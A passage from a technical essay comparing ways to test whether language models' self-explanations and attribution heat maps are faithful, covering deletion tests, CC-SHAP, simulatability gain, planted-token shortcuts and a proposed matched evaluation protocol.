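The influence of a source is easier to test than that of a word, because removing a user's suggestion from a trivia question leaves an ordinary question, while removing "hate" from a review leaves a gap in the text. A suggestion also points to one answer, which the model may be unlikely to give by chance. A review has only two possible labels, so a model that can't tell what the damaged text means might answer "negative" half the time. With four tries, Zhou and colleagues' rule would then call "hate" influential in 31% of cases and non-influential in another 31%, purely by chance. The rule would also miss redundant words such as "superb" and "wonderful". The low scores of frontier models are therefore a reason to doubt their lists of important words, but they don't show how often those lists are wrong.

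Findings about steps are another level removed from word importance. A method can build step scores from word scores, as *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) does by adding up the absolute Integrated Gradients scores of the tokens in a segment and adjusting for the segment's length. But word scores can't be recovered from step scores. For example, the check of point A had an advantage of 0.42, which can't be divided among "error", "coordinate" and "A".

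Definitions of importance also diverge more at the level of single tokens. Two definitions can be nearly unrelated for the tokens in a chain of thought, even within one model. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, scored the tokens of 100 chains of thought in two ways. Necessity is how much the correct answer's log-probability falls when they erase the model's internal state for a token. Sufficiency is how much it rises when they insert that state into a run without any reasoning. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.07, and their top 30% of tokens overlapped by 28%, about what chance would produce.

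The most useful lesson for words in the prompt is to decide which effect to measure. When a user asks a reasoning model which words of a review led to its label, the question can naturally be read to include the words' influence on the reasoning. A fair test would therefore mask each word in turn, let the model reason afresh and count the labels. With 50 replies each for the original nine-word review and its nine masked versions, the test would take 500 replies. Turning off the reasoning would take much less computation, but the model might then reach its label in a different way.

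## Can other tests put both on one scale?

A deletion test can score a heat map or a list of words, but not an explanation written in full sentences, and its result depends on how the model handles text with words missing. Other tests avoid one or both of these problems. Researchers designed most of them for either word scores or self-explanations, so they need some adaptation to compare the two.

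### Comparing the answer with the explanation

CC-SHAP, a measure by Parcalabescu and Frank, compares two heat maps from the same model. One shows how much each input word contributed to the answer, and the other shows how much it contributed to the explanation. They argue that the two should be similar if the explanation is faithful.

The contributions are Shapley values, which software estimates by running the model on random subsets of the input tokens. Let $\phi_j^t$ be the contribution of input token $j$ to output token $t$. CC-SHAP divides each contribution by the total of the absolute contributions, then averages over the $T$ tokens of the output:

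$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}$$

This gives one list of numbers for the answer, $c^A$, and another for the explanation, $c^E$. The score is the cosine similarity between them:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^A\, c_j^E}{\lVert c^A \rVert\, \lVert c^E \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the input words contributed to both in the same proportions, and −1 means they contributed in opposite ways.

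Suppose a model labels the review "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" negative, and its explanation mentions both the hatred and the interesting plot. The table uses invented numbers and, to keep the sums short, only three input words and two explanation words.

| Output | "hate" | "plot" | "interesting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: "negative" | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Explanation: "hates" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
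| Explanation: "interesting" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Explanation: average | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The score is (0.27 + 0.01 − 0.135) / (0.678 × 0.644), or about 0.33. If the explanation mentioned only the hatred, the score would be 0.83. The longer explanation is arguably more faithful, because "interesting" did affect the answer. It scores worse because "interesting" makes the label "negative" less likely but makes its own mention in the explanation more likely. Parcalabescu and Frank consider an explanation faithful only if words contribute similarly to the answer and to the explanation, and this example is a reason to doubt that.

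The study tested 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI, average scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored 0.13 to 0.18, while their base versions scored −0.11 to −0.08. Model size made no clear difference. The measure takes about four minutes per example and needs token probabilities, so it can't be used on most current closed models.

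Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP, like earlier checks, measures self-consistency and not faithfulness. A model could use different parameters to answer and to explain and still produce outputs that agree, or use the same parameters and produce outputs that conflict. CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's workings than comparing outputs does, but it still treats the model as a function from input to output.

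Nguyen and colleagues also object that comparing attributions doesn't assess what the explanation says. For example, the explanation "The word 'hate' had no effect on my answer" depends heavily on the word "hate" in the review, so it could get a high CC-SHAP score even if "hate" decided the answer.

CC-SHAP also can't show whether a heat map is better than a self-explanation, because it uses the answer's heat map as the standard. That heat map would score a perfect 1 against itself even if it were misleading.

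The choice of heat map also matters. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, replaced Shapley values with two cheaper methods, LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients. This allowed them to score about 428,000 explanations of 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions by two Llama models. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of common-sense questions:

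| Measure of similarity | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Rank correlation | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The explanations look more consistent with LIME than with Integrated Gradients when measured by cosine similarity, but much less consistent with LIME when measured by rank correlation. Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it separates good explanations from bad ones more clearly. The rank correlation with LIME averaged 0.05 for the worst of five explanations of the same answer and 0.32 for the best, while the cosine similarities differed by only 0.01. But a wide gap can also come from noise, since LIME's scores depend on random alterations of the text. Scoring the same explanation several times would show how much of the gap is due to noise.

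### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation of one decision should help an observer predict similar decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test that works on closed models. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. Another LLM then guesses the model's answer for a patient who differs only in age. If age drove the first decision, a faithful explanation should mention it and improve the guess.

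Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. They drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each, and the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Because the questions came from real data, the model never had to read text with holes in it. Five predictors guessed the answers of 18 models, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved, which they call normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

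$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men.

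Mayne and colleagues tested for self-knowledge by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
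| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The differences are statistically reliable, but the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the value came from reasons that any capable model could have given. The rest could also arise without introspection. If a model has learned that cholesterol matters more than age, it will tend to cite cholesterol for one patient and rely on it for the next, whether or not it can observe its own calculations.

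This test could include heat maps if the predictor received a map's top words instead of the written explanation. LIME and SHAP are natural candidates because, as Mayne and colleagues point out, both also aim to predict a model's behaviour on similar inputs. However, a heat map scores only the words that are present. A high score for "45 years old" doesn't show what the model would do with "65 years old", while a sentence such as "the risk rises with age" does. A fair comparison of word choice would give the predictor $k$ words from each source in the same format. The full sentence could be tested separately to show how much the extra detail helps.

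The test also needs a task in which the model's behaviour is hard to guess. A predictor doesn't need an explanation to predict that changing "hate" to "love" will probably reverse the label of a film review. If the predictor is right 98% of the time without explanations, one more correct guess in every hundred raises the NSG by 50 points, so the result is mostly noise.

A related test from Nguyen and colleagues applies one condition to word lists and free text. The model writes alternative inputs that fit the explanation, and the researcher checks whether the model gives them the same answer as the original input. If the explanation is the word "hate", the alternatives are other texts that contain "hate", and if it is a sentence, they are texts that the sentence could also explain. "Hate" would pass with "I hate this film" but fail with "I hate that I waited so long to see this masterpiece",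 so the result depends on which alternatives are likely. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another, unless it completely fixes the model's output. A researcher who compares a heat map with a self-explanation should therefore draw the alternatives for both from the same source.

### Planting the reason

Another way to judge explanations is to build a model whose reasons are known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this for word scores in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* One motivating example was a film review in which BERT's gradient norm was highest for "eastwood", while gradient times input gave the same word the lowest score. A developer who doesn't know what BERT relied on can't tell which method is right.

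Bastings and colleagues invented tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that never appeared in the original texts. They inserted the tokens into copies of some texts and labeled each copy according to its tokens. In the simplest version, a single token determines the label. In a harder version, both tokens are present and their order determines it. They added these copies to the original training data, which made each dataset 20% larger, and trained a classifier on the mixture.

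Two checks confirmed that the classifier relied on the planted tokens. It got at least 99.7% of the labels right on new texts containing those tokens. A classifier trained only on the original data got 50% on the same texts, the same as guessing, so nothing else in them could have revealed the label.

The measure is precision at $k$, the share of the $k$ planted tokens that a method ranks among its top $k$. If it ranks two planted tokens first and fifth, its precision is 0.5. These are the results on short film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older recurrent network:

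| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM on ordered pairs. The BERT results also conflict with Zhou and Shah's deletion test on RoBERTa, a similar encoder, where the gradient norm did much worse than Integrated Gradients. The planted tokens may explain part of the conflict. A token whose only role is to determine the label could have an unusually steep gradient, unlike an ordinary word such as "interesting". The gradient norm may therefore be good at finding a single strong cue but bad at ranking many weak ones.

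Bastings and colleagues did not test self-explanations, but a researcher could fine-tune an open generative model on the same mixture, ask it for $k$ words after each label and calculate their precision. A model might name "#0" only because it looks out of place, so the researcher should ask the model the same question before fine-tuning and count how often it names the token anyway. An ordinary word would be a better shortcut, provided that no training text contradicts it. The training data should also include general instructions, because training on labels alone can damage a model's ability to explain itself.

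Plunkett and colleagues ran a corresponding test for self-explanations. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on characters' choices based on random weights between −100 and 100. They then used a regression on new choices to estimate the weights the models used, which correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation between reported and used weights for the other half rose from about 0.5 to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports of preferences the researchers had not planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. People reporting their own weights reach about 0.80 at best.

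Repeating this test with an open model would allow gradients to be included in the comparison, but an attribute's weight is different from a word's score in a single choice. If ceiling height has a weight of 80 and both flats have the same ceilings, ceiling height doesn't affect the choice between them. A correct heat map would then score it near zero, even though a correct self-report would give its weight as 80. To make the two comparable, the researcher would need to either ask the model about its reasons for that one choice or estimate the weights from heat maps of many choices.

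Researchers can also plant reasons in a model to check whether a faithfulness metric works. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only for the first copy, so a good metric should score it higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer" for that copy.

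Zaman and Srivastava tried seven metrics, including CC-SHAP and a form of simulatability, on two open models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and all seven often did no better than chance. Metrics with continuous scores did better than yes-or-no ones, partly because Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. This is a serious warning, but it doesn't directly apply to the test by Mayne and colleagues, because the simulatability metric here checks whether an explanation helps predict the answer to the same question, not to a related one. It is also uncertain whether the models used some of the planted reasons. In an object-counting task, the right answer is the same with or without the false facts, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used them.

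### Training explanations with word scores

Word scores can also be used to train models to explain themselves. Doi and colleagues scored words by occlusion, with "[REDACTED]" as the mask, and trained Tulu 2 to name the word with the largest effect. They mixed 50,000 of these examples with 10,000 of the model's original instructions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which masking the one word the model named changed its label.

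| Task | 7B, before → after | 13B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of social media posts | 12.0 → 30.0 | 14.0 → 25.5 |
| Relation between two sentences | 19.9 → 45.7 | 17.7 → 29.9 |
| Topic of news titles | 24.8 → 19.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |

The training helped in five of the six cases. Training on correct labels instead had little effect or made the explanations worse. Words chosen by occlusion, the method the model was trained to imitate, flipped 34.2% of the smaller model's labels on a sample of the social media posts, and the trained model came close to that rate.

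This test is circular, because the training rewards the model for finding the word with the largest masking effect and the test measures masking effects with the same marker. A high score therefore shows that the model learned to find such words, but not that masking is the right definition of importance. The training might also make the model more sensitive to masking in general. Masking random words before and after training would show whether it did.

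Doi and colleagues have some less circular evidence. The 13-billion-parameter model, trained only to name words in social media posts, also improved by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news titles. It also got better at editing posts to reverse its own label, although it had not been trained to write edits. The trained model named different kinds of words for different tasks, such as "hate" for sentiment and "Iraq" for news, and they suggest this means it had not just learned a fixed trick. This difference in words is weak evidence, since anyone who understood the two tasks would choose different words.

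*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses word scores without training. A model answers a question and writes an explanation, then receives a list of five important words and revises the explanation, up to three times. The list comes from attention weights, from Integrated Gradients or from the model itself. To test the result, the researchers insert a random adjective or adverb into the question. If this changes the model's answer but the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

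Across four models and three tasks, the average rate of unfaithful explanations was 54.8% without revision. After revision, it fell to 36.0% with attention weights, 36.3% with Integrated Gradients and 37.2% with the words the model named. The researchers take the small differences between these three rates as a sign that models can identify important words without attribution methods.

The test can't support this conclusion, because it only checks whether the inserted word appears in the explanation. Longer explanations did better, as they mention more words. In a 15-word question, five words chosen at random would include the inserted one a third of the time. The main comparison has no random-word baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right words. Still, this test is less circular than masking, because it doesn't use attribution scores to judge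 the explanations.

Admoni and colleagues provide the best evidence on circularity. For each question, they sampled five explanations and trained the model to prefer the one whose heat map best matched the answer's. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions but not to other attribution methods. A model trained to be consistent according to LIME, for example, did not become more consistent according to Integrated Gradients. If that model had been tested only with LIME, its explanations would have seemed more faithful in general. Training on measured changes in the answer, as CREDIT does, avoids attribution scores but still ties the explanation to one kind of change. Explanations should therefore be tested with a different method from the one that supplied the training signal.

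### A matched protocol

None of these experiments compares gradients with a model's own list of words on equal terms. The following protocol would do so for a task such as classifying film reviews.

1. Choose one open, instruction-tuned model that does the task well and doesn't give nearly every text the same label.
2. Use one prompt that asks only for the label, and request the explanation in the next message of the same conversation.
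3. State the attribution contract. For example, the score could be the logit of the chosen label minus the logit of the other one, with the instructions held fixed and only the words of the review eligible for credit.
4. Put the same definition in the request, by asking which words' removal would most reduce the model's preference for its label. This also makes clear that words supporting the other label don't count.
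5. Score whole words. Add up the gradient-based scores of a word's pieces, and number repeated words so that the model can specify which "good" it means.
6. Set $k$ for each review to the number of words that people highlighted, and take $k$ words from each method. If the model names a word that isn't in the review, ask again and report how often this happened.
7. Add three baselines: $k$ random words, the words that people highlighted, and $k$ words that a different LLM names as reasons for the same label. If the other LLM's list does as well as the model's own, common knowledge is enough to explain the result.
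8. Run at least two tests that rest on different assumptions.

The last step is necessary because tests often disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to the same self-explanations, and the metrics disagreed on about half of them. The exact share partly reflects their cut-off, since they counted only the top quarter of scores on one metric as faithful. If the other metric passed half of the explanations, two unrelated metrics would also disagree half the time. The two metrics would then agree about as often as expected by chance, which supports Dhaini and colleagues' advice not to treat any single metric as the truth.

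The deletion and planted-word tests complement each other. Deletion measures the effect of words that occur naturally in the text, but it damages the text. Planting a word avoids this damage but relies on an artificial cue. To plant the word, the researcher would fine-tune a copy of the model on reviews in which a rare but ordinary word, such as "Tuesday", determines the label. Both tests should use this copy so that they evaluate explanations of the same model, and the reviews for the deletion test should not contain "Tuesday".

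The two results are more informative together. If the words in the model's own list flip many labels but don't include "Tuesday", the model is probably naming words that people would choose, which happen to matter in ordinary reviews. If the heat map highlights "Tuesday" but the words it ranks highly flip few labels, the method can detect one strong cue but ranks weaker evidence badly. A method that passes both tests is more trustworthy than one that does very well on only one.

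The test also needs enough reviews to detect a small difference. Suppose that in 10% of reviews only deleting the heat map's words flips the label, and in 5% only deleting the model's own words does. With 100 reviews, the standard error of this five-point difference is 3.8 points, so the experiment would probably not detect it. With 1,000 reviews, the standard error is 1.2 points. Running the deletion test on that many reviews would be practical, since each review needs only one backward pass for the plain gradient, one more reply for the list, and one more run of the label prompt for each set of deleted words.
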